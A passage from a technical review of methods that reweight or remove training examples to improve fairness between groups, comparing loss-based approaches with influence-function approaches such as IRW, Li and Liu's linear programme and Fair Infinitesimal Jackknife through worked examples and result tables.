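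Most of IRW's extra running time comes from computing a separate gradient for each example. On COMPAS, Li and colleagues measured 4.9 seconds for IRW and 2.2 seconds each for CVaR and Blind Pareto Fairness. On CelebA, an epoch took 3.5 minutes with IRW and 1.4 minutes with each of the other two, even though IRW used gradients from only the last few layers. They say it is still an open question which layers to use.

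### The missing Hessian

With F as the fairness measure, the general formula that Wang and colleagues use in *FairIF* gives example i a fairness influence of

−∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Replacing the Hessian H with the identity matrix leaves −∇Fᵀgᵢ, which is the one-step score with its sign reversed. The signs differ because a positive influence means more weight raises F, while a positive score means more weight lowers it. Using the identity matrix means assuming that the training loss curves equally in every direction.

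If the curvature is uneven, an example can be helpful by its score but harmful by its influence, or the reverse. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 100 along the second. Let ∇F be (1, 1) and the example's gradient be (1, −2).

- The one-step score is 1 − 2 = −1, so IRW gives the example no weight.
- The fairness influence is −(1/1 − 2/100) = −0.98, so more weight on the example would lower F once training had finished.

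The example pushes the second parameter in a harmful direction, but the parameter would hardly move in the end because changing it would sharply increase the loss on the other training examples. A single step is too short to show this effect.

The score works at any point in the training of a deep network because it doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss or the Hessian to be invertible. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) keeps the Hessian and makes the calculation manageable by retraining only the last layer.

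### Results against other methods

The main experiment used the Adult, Law School, COMPAS and CelebA data sets. Li and colleagues divided the people in each into four groups, by gender and race for the first three and by gender and youth for CelebA. They set α to the smallest group's true share and ran every method ten times.

The version of the paper that Li and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in July 2025 adds a comparison with Reckoner, a method that doesn't use α and learns from examples on which the model has low confidence. The last method in the table, MiniMax Pareto Fairness, uses the group labels during training. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

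| | Adult | Law School | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| CVaR | 69.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 76.9 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 90.3 |
| Reckoner | 78.3 | 77.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| IRW | 79.8 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 91.1 |
| MiniMax Pareto Fairness | 81.2 | 78.7 | 63.9 | 91.6 |

IRW had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods without group labels on all four data sets. It led Blind Pareto Fairness by 8.2 points on COMPAS but by only 0.8 points on CelebA. Results varied enough between runs that chance could explain the CelebA lead and IRW's 0.4-point lead over Reckoner on Law School. Blind Pareto Fairness had higher overall accuracy on CelebA, at 92.9% against IRW's 92.4%. IRW was at most 1.4 points worse than the method that used the group labels, and it was slightly better on COMPAS.

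Accuracy can be misleading on Adult because high earners are a minority. Li and colleagues therefore also measured F1, which combines the share of predicted high earners who really are with the share of actual high earners the model finds. IRW's F1 was 0.57 overall and 0.50 in the worst group. Blind Pareto Fairness scored 0.48 and 0.41, and none of the other methods without group labels exceeded 0.23 in the worst group.

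An estimate of α may be wrong, so Li and colleagues also tried values from a third of the true share to five times that share. DRO and CVaR were sensitive to the choice, while IRW and Blind Pareto Fairness were much less so.

The main comparison may understate what loss-based methods can do. Li and colleagues ran Blind Pareto Fairness with its default settings on every data set, although they note that it has several settings and controls.

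The true share of the smallest group may also be a poor choice of α for these methods. Worst-case training collapses when α is below the critical share of Martinez and colleagues, which is twice the best possible error rate, and the true share probably is. Every method in the table misclassified at least 14% of people in Adult and about a third in COMPAS, so unless a much better classifier exists, the critical shares are close to 30% and 65%. The α used was 4.78% for Adult and 9.46% for COMPAS. On Adult, DRO and CVaR had overall accuracies of 76% and 75%, about the same as guessing that nobody earns more than $50,000.

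The November 2024 preprint is inconsistent about DRO. In the text, Li and colleagues write that DRO had the smallest gap on Adult between overall and worst-group accuracy, and was more than 20 points less accurate than IRW. In their table, DRO has the largest gap, 6.7 points compared with 4.6 for IRW, and its accuracy is only 8 points lower than IRW's. The published version keeps the table's figures but drops the claim.

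### Comparison with ordinary training

Neither version of the paper reports results for ordinary training, so the main table can't show whether IRW improves on it. Some of the same researchers tested ordinary training on these data sets in the paper that introduced VFair, the loss-based method designed to make all losses similar. The table below combines worst-group accuracies from Wang, Li and colleagues with those for IRW.

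| | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.2 | 63.2 | 89.8 |
| ARL | 80.1 | 63.3 | 89.8 |
| VFair | 80.4 | 63.9 | 91.1 |
| IRW | 79.8 | 64.6 | 91.1 |

The two papers report almost identical figures for MiniMax Pareto Fairness on Adult and COMPAS, which suggests that their experiments on those data sets are comparable. On Law School, one paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.7% for this method and the other reports 78.7%, so the table leaves that data set out. CelebA can't be checked in the same way, and the data may differ between the papers because Li and colleagues removed images with contradictory hair-colour labels.

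IRW did about as well as ordinary training on Adult and slightly better on COMPAS and CelebA. It beat Blind Pareto Fairness by a wide margin on COMPAS, mainly because that method scored almost 7 points below ordinary training. ARL and VFair scored within about 1.3 points of IRW on all three data sets, and both were slightly ahead on Adult. Like ARL and VFair, IRW seems to avoid the damage that DRO and CVaR cause when α is small.

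The F1 results may be less favourable to IRW. Wang, Li and colleagues report that ordinary training on Adult gives an F1 of 0.75 overall and 0.72 in the worst group, both far above IRW's figures. But the two papers may have computed F1 differently. Some researchers calculate it for the rarer class alone, while others average it over both classes, which usually gives a higher number on Adult. DRO's scores are similar in the two papers, but that isn't enough to rule out that they computed F1 differently.

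### Which people and examples gain weight

Li and colleagues checked whether IRW finds the worst-off group, which they identified as the one with the lowest test accuracy. On all four data sets, IRW tended to give members of this group higher weights than other people. At almost every cut-off, they also made up a larger share of IRW's most heavily weighted examples than of Blind Pareto Fairness's.

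On Adult, however, the worst-off group makes up about 63% of the data. Most people in Adult are white and most are men, so this group is almost certainly white men. More of them have high incomes, which probably makes their incomes harder to predict than in a group where nearly everyone earns less. A*STAR's *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026), an article from the Singapore research agency where most of the team works, describes the method as needing an estimate of the size of the most vulnerable group. The Adult experiment used the size of the smallest group, which did not have the lowest accuracy.

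The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that Rawlsian methods look for the least advantaged group through the decision process itself, which limits how well they can achieve distributive justice. White men in the Adult dataset are a clear example, since the group a model predicts least accurately need not be disadvantaged in any other sense. Li and colleagues did not test IRW on demographic parity or equal opportunity, which they consider unsuitable for their setting, so their results don't show whether the method narrows gaps in the decisions people receive.

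IRW's weights mostly rise with loss. In classification, an example's gradient usually shrinks as the model's error on it falls, so well-fitted examples tend to have scores close to zero. Li and colleagues plotted weight against loss for one random batch from each data set at the end of training. Many low-loss examples had a weight of zero. On Law School, COMPAS and CelebA, some of the highest-loss examples had gradients that did not align with the target gradient, so they had less weight than some examples with lower losses.

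On CelebA, IRW's weights differed most from those a loss-based rule would give. Many examples with very small losses had weights above the ordinary 1, and some with the highest losses had weights below it. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that IRW finds examples that help fairness even when their own losses are negligible, but they did not test whether the extra weight on those examples was what helped. In the first epoch on CelebA, nearly all the weights were within about 2% of 1, so IRW began very close to ordinary training.

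IRW's goal gives less reason to depart from the order of the losses than its weights might suggest, because F is the same quantity that CVaR minimises. Suppose that every example's loss is convex in the parameters and that weighted training has a single solution. Then some set of weights that is zero for every example below the loss cut-off produces the model with the lowest possible F, and so solves IRW's own two-level problem.

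The differences between IRW and CVaR must then come from how each method approaches the solution using small batches and a limited number of steps. If IRW reached the minimum of F on Adult with α at 4.78%, it would probably make the same useless constant prediction as other worst-case methods. Its good accuracy suggests it stops well short of that minimum. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the argument is only a guide for them.

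### Removing outliers

A target made up of the highest losses will also include mislabelled examples. Li and colleagues therefore developed a variant, IRWO, designed to remove outliers once per epoch. It subtracts the average gradient from every example's gradient, then measures the angle between each pair of centred gradients. A clustering algorithm uses these angles to find examples with few close neighbours, and IRWO deletes them. The search covers the whole training set because members of a small group could look like outliers within a single batch.

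The tests used COMPAS and CelebA, which earlier researchers believed to contain outliers. For CelebA, Li and colleagues kept the images with contradictory labels that they had removed from the main experiment. They compared IRWO with ARL and three other methods:

- DORO treats a fixed share of the highest-loss examples as outliers.
- GraSP clusters the gradients to find both outliers and likely groups.
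- GoG extends ARL with a graph of the similarities between gradients.

The worst-group accuracies, again in per cent, were as follows.

| | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ARL | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| DORO | 52.4 | 73.5 |
| GraSP | 55.9 | 89.7 |
| GoG | 61.4 | 88.6 |
| IRWO | 63.9 | 92.1 |

IRWO came first on both data sets, but its lead over the next-best method was small relative to the variation between runs. It's unclear how much removing outliers contributed. On COMPAS, IRWO's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than plain IRW's (63.9% against 64.6%), and its overall accuracy was slightly higher. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was a point higher than IRW's, but the two experiments used different versions of the data. Li and colleagues did not add known outliers to test whether IRWO would delete them and keep unusual but correctly labelled people.

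Removing outliers is also slow. IRWO took more than 70 seconds on COMPAS and more than 35 minutes per epoch on CelebA, at least ten times as long as IRW. According to A*STAR, the researchers are working to reduce IRW's computing demands and make it practical on a larger scale.

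## The case for weighting by effect on a measured gap between groups

IRW and the loss-based methods work without group labels, so they can only look for people the model fits badly. A bank that knows which group some of its applicants belong to can measure the gap in approvals directly. In the earlier loan example, a method that helps the group with the lower accuracy would focus on group A, even though creditworthy applicants in group B had a lower chance of approval. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *Fairness Without Harm* that worst-case methods in effect define fairness as equal accuracy, which doesn't fit common definitions such as demographic parity and equalised odds.

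Researchers can instead base the weights on fairness influence, which estimates how changing a training example's weight would change the gap between groups. The formula uses group labels only to calculate the gap, so researchers who measure the gap on a validation set need group labels for that set but not for the training data. Li and Liu turn the estimates into weights with a linear programme. *FairIF* and *IFFair* use other rules, and a later section compares the results.

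### Closing the gap with the least change

Li and Liu first train the model with equal weights. For each training example i they then estimate how the validation results would change if they removed it. Let f be the smooth version of the gap, V the total loss on the validation set and H the Hessian of the summed training loss. The estimated changes in the gap and in the loss are

aᵢ = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

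bᵢ = ∇V(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Let dᵢ be the amount of weight they take away from example i, so that its new weight is wᵢ = 1 − dᵢ. They look for the values of dᵢ that

minimise Σᵢ dᵢ, subject to Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ = −f(θ̂), Σᵢ bᵢdᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ dᵢ ≤ 1

The first constraint closes the estimated gap, and the second keeps the estimated validation loss from rising. Removing as little weight as possible preserves most of the data, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new people. The problem is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Li and Liu report that it takes a few seconds for more than 30,000 training examples.

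The table shows an invented case with four examples and a gap of 0.10.

| Example | Change in gap if removed | Change in loss if removed | Weight removed | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.06 | +4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | −0.05 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | −0.04 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | +0.03 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

P has the largest effect on the gap. Removing all of P and four fifths of Q would close the gap with a total change of 1.8 instead of 2, but the estimated loss would rise by 3.2. The programme therefore removes only half of P and makes up the difference with R.

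Li and Liu let weights fall but not rise. Raising the weights of some examples can have the same effect as lowering the weights of others, and they saw no clear benefit from allowing both.

Li and Liu's method, which they describe as soft downweighting, mostly deletes examples in practice. A linear programme with two constraints, not counting the limits on each variable, has an optimal solution in which at most two variables lie strictly between their limits. P and R are those two in the table. In a data set of thousands, nearly every weight is therefore 0 or 1. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) reports that running Li and Liu's code produced no weights between 0 and 1.

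Sometimes no set of removals can close the estimated gap without raising the loss. In that case, Li and Liu reduce the gap as far as possible while limiting the total weight removed. They also tune how much of the estimated gap to close, because the estimates become less accurate as more examples are removed. They got their equal opportunity results on Adult by setting the programme to close only half of the estimated gap. This suggests the removals had a larger real effect than the formula predicted, as in the earlier example with the mean of three numbers.

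### Why such weights exist

Li and Liu prove that some set of removals lowers the estimated equal-opportunity gap without raising the estimated validation loss. Besides the usual assumptions of influence functions, the theorem requires that

- the gap is not already at a local minimum,
- the gradients of the gap and of the validation loss are linearly independent, which means that neither is a multiple of the other, and
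- the gradients of the training examples span the whole parameter space, so that some combination of them points in any given direction.

The last condition usually holds when the training examples are varied and far outnumber the parameters. It fails when there is only one training example, because changing that example's weight can't change the model. The proof has four steps.

1. Because the two gradients are linearly independent, the parameters can move in some direction that lowers the gap and does not raise the loss.
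2. Because the training gradients span the space, some combination of weight changes moves the parameters that way. It may involve raising some weights.
3. At the minimum of the training loss, the examples' gradients add up to zero, so lowering every weight by the same amount has no effect on the parameters. One can therefore lower all the weights together until none is above 1.
4. If some weights are now negative, shrinking all the changes by a common factor fixes this and keeps the direction the same.

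The theorem is weaker than the paper's title, *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost*, might suggest. It guarantees some improvement in the estimates, but not how much, and the shrinking in step 4 could make the improvement small. The proof also isn't specific to fairness, since the same argument works for any two smooth quantities whose gradients are linearly independent.

The argument also depends on the training and validation sets being different. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training set, which leaves some room to reduce the loss on other data. If the two sets were identical, the gradient of the validation loss would be zero and the second condition would fail. By the linear estimate, small changes in weight would not affect the loss, but any that moved the parameters would raise it slightly. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether fairness can improve without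 raising the loss.

### Unequal base rates

The same theorem holds for demographic parity, but the possible improvement there has a limit. In Adult, 31.2% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 19.9 percentage points.

A group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its share of positive predictions and its share of positive labels. If a model predicts high income at the same rate for men and women, their error rates must add up to at least 19.9 points. The theorem shows only that an imperfect model may still be able to get closer to parity without losing accuracy. Li and Liu claim fairness without a loss of accuracy only for equal opportunity, which a perfect classifier satisfies.

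Unequal base rates also affect who bears the cost. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied an older method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, which does not use influence. It gives everyone with the same group and label the same weight:

w = (share of everyone with this label) / (share of this group with this label)

In one of their simulations, a minority of 20% had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The overall rate was 10.7%, so sick members of the minority got a weight of 0.79 and other sick people a weight of 1.07. The gap in missed cases narrowed, but about three quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the minority. Its rate of missed cases rose by 6 points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the pattern was the same for six types of classifier.

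The labels in these simulations were accurate. If doctors instead miss more cases in a minority group, the group's recorded rate may be too low, and the same weighting could partly correct the bias. Li and Liu's second constraint would not necessarily prevent the harm in the simulations, because it limits only the total validation loss, to which a small group contributes little.

### Biased labels

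Lowering weights also fits Li and Liu's account of the source of unfairness. They suppose that the sensitive attribute unconsciously influenced the people who assigned the labels, so some unqualified members of the favoured group have positive labels and some qualified members of the other group have negative ones. The ideal method would give less weight to the mislabelled examples and leave the rest unchanged. Rules like Kamiran and Calders's can't do this, because they treat correct and incorrect labels in a subgroup alike.

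Loss-based weighting would tend to give more weight to wrong labels that widen the gap. Suppose a bank's records wrongly list a creditworthy woman as a defaulter. A model trained on mostly correct records predicts that she will repay, so her example has a high loss, and a method such as CVaR gives it more weight. Weighting by effect on the gap would probably give it less, because the example teaches the model to refuse women like her. The contrast is weaker when the bias is widespread, because the model then learns the bias and the wrong labels no longer have unusually high losses.

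Widespread bias is a problem for Li and Liu's method too. Their validation labels come from the same source as their training labels, so they are likely to contain the same bias. Equal opportunity compares only people with positive labels, so creditworthy women listed as defaulters don't count towards the gap.

Li and Liu's evidence for the hypothesis is weak. On Adult, they compared flipping the labels of examples with reducing their weight, and found that flipping could change the gap more. This would be expected for logistic regression even if every label were correct, because flipping a label moves the parameters in the same direction as deleting the example, only further. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, flipping has about five times the estimated effect of deletion.

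Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, provide better evidence. They estimate how a gap would change if a training example had a different label, group or feature. They use the formula for fairness influence, but replace the example's gradient with the difference between the gradients of the original and altered examples. Changing a label is simple, but changing the group usually affects other features too, so they train a generative network to turn a record from one group into a realistic record from another.

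They then replaced the highest-scoring examples with their altered versions and retrained the model. Changing labels greatly reduced the gaps on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, but not on synthetic data with correct labels. It worked better on the synthetic data once they added wrong labels. This supports the idea that biased or noisy labels contribute to unfairness in the real data sets, though it doesn't show how many of the changed labels were wrong. In a separate test, Yao and Liu flipped labels in Adult at rates that differed between groups, then used the scores to find the flipped labels with high precision.

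Deleting examples worked less well on the synthetic data, which had only 1,000 examples. Li and Liu's method could have the same difficulty on small data sets.

### Tests on four data sets

Li and Liu tested their method on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, a data set for predicting violent crime in US communities.

| | Training / validation / test examples | Groups | Positive labels in each group |
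|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22,622 / 7,540 / 15,060 | men, women | 31.2%, 11.3% |
| COMPAS | 3,700 / 1,234 / 1,233 | white, non-white | 60.9%, 51.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,196 / 399 / 399 | by share of Black residents, split at 6% | 88.7%, 53.7% |
| German Credit | 600 / 200 / 200 | by age, split at 30 | 74.2%, 64.3% |

The experiments used logistic regression on all four data sets and also a small neural network on Adult and COMPAS. They retrained only the last layer of the network.

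They compared the method with several others that alter the data or its weights:

- Massaging, Reweigh and Preferential, all by Kamiran and Calders, change labels, weights or the sampling of examples using simple statistics.
- Disparate Impact Remover transforms the features so that they reveal less about the group.
- Label Bias assumes that the recorded labels are biased and learns weights to correct them.
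- ARL is the loss-based method of Lahoti and colleagues.

For the neural network, they added two methods that train the classifier against an adversary.

In most comparisons, Li and Liu's method narrowed the gap while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In a few, the gap shrank a lot but accuracy fell a little, and they attribute the drop in accuracy to errors in estimating the effect of removing many examples together. The other methods mostly lost noticeable accuracy when they improved fairness. Kamiran and Calders's three methods did not reliably improve fairness and sometimes widened the equal-opportunity gap. The adversarial methods needed careful tuning, and their results varied widely between runs.

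These results provide little evidence about the merits of loss-based weighting. ARL was the only loss-based method in the comparison, and Li and Liu don't discuss its results separately. ARL also uses no group labels and aims to help the worst-off group, whereas Li and Liu's method used group labels on the validation set to reduce the same gaps they measured on the test set.

To check the influence estimates, Li and Liu removed 500 randomly chosen examples from Adult one at a time and retrained the model after each removal. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in both the gap and the loss. Removing some of the examples improved both. For groups of 250 examples, about 1% of the training data, the estimates still correlated strongly with the actual changes but had larger errors.

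### Deleting examples without retraining

Li and Liu retrain the model once they have chosen the weights. For a large model this may cost too much, and Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, leave it out. The infinitesimal jackknife is another name for the first-order estimate behind influence functions. Since the estimate predicts the parameters that the model would have without certain examples, one can simply adopt those parameters. If D is the set of examples to delete, the new parameters are

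θ̂ + Σ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), with the sum over the examples z in D and H again the Hessian of the summed training loss

The estimated change in the gap from deleting D is a sum with one term per example, so the estimate is lowest when D contains exactly the examples whose weight widens the gap. But the estimate becomes unreliable when D is large, so Sattigeri and colleagues delete the most influential examples first and stop when the gap on the validation set no longer falls.

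They also tried a version that lowers the validation loss along with the gap, much as Li and Liu's programme prevents the loss from rising. They dropped this version because it showed no consistent benefit in early experiments.

On Adult, mitigating the influence of the 500 most influential examples reduced the demographic parity gap from 18 percentage points to 1. On a data set about public health insurance in California, the gap between Black and white people fell from 22 points to 1. Over ten runs on each data set, the method generally left smaller gaps than four existing methods, two that act during training and two that adjust a trained model's predictions. Those methods often balanced accuracy and fairness better when Sattigeri and colleagues applied them after their own method.

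They also used CivilComments to test classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model. The two groups were comments that mention Muslims and all other comments. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments), followed by the demographic parity gap in percentage points. The gap penalty method adds the gap to the training loss.

| | Linear classifier | Non-linear classifier |
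|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.4% / 24.6 | 59.3% / 26.1 |
| Gap penalty | 57.5% / 18.5 | 58.2% / 5.4 |
| Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife | 57.1% / 1.1 | 58.6% / 0.8 |

The gaps almost disappeared, and balanced accuracy fell by about one point. But guessing would score 50%, so these classifiers were already poor and had little accuracy to lose. The gap penalty also had a fixed strength, and a stronger penalty might have reduced the gap further. For equalised odds, the lead over the gap penalty was small. The two gaps added up to 12.5 points against 13.3 with the linear classifier, and 12.6 against 14.4 with the non-linear one.

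### Scoring examples under a fairness penalty

Many fairness methods weight all examples equally and add a penalty to the training objective, so that the model minimizes the average loss plus λ times a smooth version of the gap. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) examines how each example affects such a model. If the gap is a sum with one term per example, an example's influence is the sum of two parts, one from its loss and one from its term in the penalty.

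They use a one-step estimate without the Hessian. For demographic parity, removing example i changes the model's output for example j, through the penalty, by about

± λ (η/n) K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where η is the step size and K is the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs for the two examples. K is large when a training step on one example strongly affects the output for the other. The sign depends on the group of example i. Neither the label nor the loss of example i appears in the formula, so two people with the same features and group have the same score even if the model fits one of them well and the other badly.

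Wang, Wang and Liu tested the scores by deleting the training examples with the smallest effect on the gap, in either direction, and then training with the demographic parity penalty. They compared this with deleting examples at random and with deleting them according to their influence on the loss.

- On Adult, the best balance came from keeping only 20–40% of the data. Below 40%, the gap was much smaller than with the other two ways of deleting, and accuracy was similar to that of the loss-based selection as long as more than 20% remained. With less than 10% of the data, the gap became large again.
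- On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles, the gap between men and women shrank steadily as they removed more data. Accuracy dropped sharply once less than 20% remained.
- On a set of online comments with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap also narrowed, but the toxicity classifier made no useful predictions with less than 20% of the data.

Sattigeri and colleagues start from a model without a fairness penalty and delete the examples that most widen its gap. Wang, Wang and Liu use a penalty, so they instead keep the examples through which it has the most effect, whether those examples widen or narrow the gap. On Adult, their selection balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as an existing method that used all the data, so its main advantage was needing fewer examples.

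### Choosing which new data to label

Fairness influence can also help decide which data to collect. Pang and colleagues start with a small labelled training set, a large pool of unlabelled examples and a validation set with group labels. They argue that reweighting a fixed data set eventually forces a choice between accuracy and fairness, while new data can improve both. Their method also avoids the privacy risks of collecting group labels for all of the new data.

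In each round, the method

1. guesses a label for every example in the pool,
2. calculates one-step scores that estimate how training on the example would change the validation loss and the gap,
3. discards examples that would raise either one and ranks the rest by how much they would narrow the gap,
4. obtains the true labels of the top examples and checks the scores again, and
5. trains on the examples that pass, rejecting the new model if its validation accuracy is too low.

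In effect, this gives each new example a weight of 0 or 1. Pang and colleagues compared the method with adding random examples from the pool and with *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The groups are defined by gender in CelebA, age in Adult and race in COMPAS.

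| | Random examples | Just Train Twice | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 84.0 / 5.9 | 67.9 / 4.5 | 84.5 / 3.2 |
| CelebA, attractive | 69.3 / 25.0 | 60.5 / 8.3 | 67.4 / 11.2 |
| CelebA, young | 69.8 / 7.5 | 77.4 / 8.3 | 77.3 / 4.1 |
| CelebA, big nose | 75.7 / 19.0 | 75.8 / 22.3 | 78.0 / 4.6 |
| Adult | 75.8 / 12.7 | 74.2 / 14.9 | 75.7 / 11.3 |
| COMPAS | 68.6 / 25.3 | 63.0 / 14.1 | 69.4 / 24.1 |

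Choosing examples by influence gave a smaller gap than random selection in all six tasks, but only by about a point on Adult and COMPAS. It did not improve demographic parity on Adult, where the gap was 21.4 points, against 20.9 for random examples. The large improvement on the "big nose" task is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over the three runs was 7.2 points, more than the gap itself.

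*Just Train Twice* had the smallest gap on two tasks, but its accuracy was 6 to 9 points lower than with random examples. On three others, its gap was larger than with random examples. Pang and colleagues fixed its extra weight at 20, although Liu and colleagues had found it essential to tune the method with group labels. A tuned version might have done better, and the validation set already had group labels that could have been used for tuning.

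The validation set can be small. When Pang and colleagues reduced it to nearly 400 images on CelebA, the method kept its accuracy and a low gap between groups. They add that the set has to be clean and informative, because every score depends on it.

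## When an example's loss misleads about its effect on fairness

An example's loss measures only how badly the model fits it now. Its influence on fairness also depends on which way the model would move to fit it better, and that move may hurt the worst-off group. Loss-based weighting, which gives extra weight to the worst-fitted examples in order to help that group, may therefore harm it.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and F is the average loss of the worst-off group. The gradient of F is (1, 1), and the Hessian of the training loss is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5. The table shows three invented training examples. The one-step score is the inner product of (1, 1) with the example's gradient. The score that includes the inverse Hessian replaces (1, 1) with (0.5, 2), which comes from dividing the first component by 2 and the second by 0.5.

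| Example | Loss | Gradient | One-step score | Score with inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A positive score means more weight on the example would lower F, so the last column is the fairness influence with its sign reversed. A loss-based rule would give A the most weight and C the least, but both scores rank C highest and A lowest. More weight on A would make the model worse for the group, while more weight on C would help the group even though the model already fits C fairly well.

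B's effect changes sign because the curvature is uneven, as in the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 100. A single step on B would do the group more harm than good, but the other training examples limit the harmful change, so B helps overall. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* calls weighting by last-step gradients alone "shortsighted" because it ignores this curvature.

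### Can a badly fitted example have no gradient?

Li and colleagues support their method, IRW, with the more extreme case of an example that has a high loss but a zero gradient. They say this can happen in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero and pass back no gradient when their input is negative. However, this can't happen in a standard classifier.

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label, the loss is L = −ln p, so p = e^(−L). The final layer usually adds a trainable constant, the output bias, to each class's score before turning the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the recorded class's bias is p − 1. A gradient is at least as long as any one of its components, so

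size of the gradient ≥ 1 − p = 1 − e^(−L)

This holds even if every ReLU in the network outputs zero. The gradient's size is at least 0.92 for a loss of 2.5 and at least 0.33 for a loss of 0.4. The gradient can be zero if the final layer has no bias and all the units feeding into it output zero. But then every class gets the same score, so in a two-class task each class has probability 0.5 and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

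IRW gives a weight of zero to any example whose gradient points away from the target gradient, however large the example's gradient is. So the zero weights in the distribution that Li and colleagues cite as evidence don't show that those examples' gradients are zero.

The argument does work for some other losses. If the model computes p with the logistic function and the loss is (1 − p)², the derivative with respect to the bias is −2p(1 − p)². This approaches zero as p does, so an example the model gets completely wrong has the highest possible loss and almost no gradient. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes losses designed to have this property. For examples that are probably mislabelled, their gradient is either zero or pushes the model away from the recorded label.

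### Weighting by gradient size

With cross-entropy, then, high-loss examples always have sizeable gradients, and the difference between loss and influence lies mainly in direction. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, use gradients but ignore their direction. Their method looks for examples that break a misleading pattern, such as a waterbird on land. It has three steps:

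1. Train a deliberately biased model with a loss that favours easy examples.
2. Measure the size of each example's cross-entropy gradient in the last layer.
3. Continue training on batches that include each example with a probability proportional to that size.

Sampling an example more often has the same average effect as giving it more weight. On CelebA, the influence-based method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 81.5% for *Just Train Twice* and 47.7% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, it reached 70.6%, compared with 69.3% for *Just Train Twice* and 58.6% for ordinary training. The method did not need group labels to choose weights. The figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper.

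Gradient size usually ranks examples much as loss does. In the table above, A and B both have gradients of size 1.12 and C has one of size 0.5, so weighting by gradient size would also favour A, the most harmful example. With two classes, the size of the last-layer gradient is proportional to 1 − e^(−L) times a factor that depends only on the example's features, so if two examples have equally long feature vectors, the one with the higher loss always has the larger gradient.

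Weights based on loss can rise more steeply than weights based on gradient size. Ahn and colleagues analyse a model with one parameter θ, a majority whose members each have loss ½(θ + a)² and a minority whose members each have loss ½(θ − a)². With a = 1, 90 people in the majority and 10 in the minority, ordinary training gives θ = −0.8, where gradients have size 0.2 in the majority and 1.8 in the minority. Sampling in proportion to gradient size therefore draws equally from the two groups and moves θ to 0, where both groups have the same loss. At θ = −0.8, the losses are 0.02 in the majority and 1.62 in the minority, so sampling in proportion to loss would draw 90% of examples from the minority. That would move θ to 0.8 and make the model as unfair to the majority as it had been to the minority.

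Ahn and colleagues also tested their method with loss in place of gradient size, on a coloured-digit recognition task where only 0.5% of the training images broke the link between digit and colour. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 30.6%, well below the 60.9% that ordinary training reached. But when they replaced loss with gradient size in an older method that compares the losses of two models, accuracy rose only from 91.4% to 93.3%. Gradient size can work better than loss, but neither comparison tests whether the gradient's direction matters.

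*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) measures an example's influence on its own loss, gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the training loss. This quantity measures the gradient's size, adjusted for curvature. It can't be negative when the training loss curves upwards in every direction, so it can't identify an example that would harm a group. Researchers often use it to find wrong labels, because a high value means the rest of the data does not support the recorded label.

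The measure was less successful at finding examples that break a misleading pattern. On most of the biased data sets Jung and colleagues tried, fewer than 25% of the examples it selected broke the pattern. They explain that a seagull photographed in a desert still looks like a seagull, so it doesn't stand out much once a model has partly learned what seagulls look like. Precision improved when they computed the measure after only five passes through the data, when the model still relied mostly on the background.

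### When loss and influence agree

Logistic regression shows when the two rankings agree. For an example with features x and label y (0 or 1), let q be the predicted probability that the label is 1. The example's gradient is (q − y)x. If the target is a single example with features x′, label y′ and prediction q′, the one-step score is

(q′ − y′)(q − y)(x′ᵀx)

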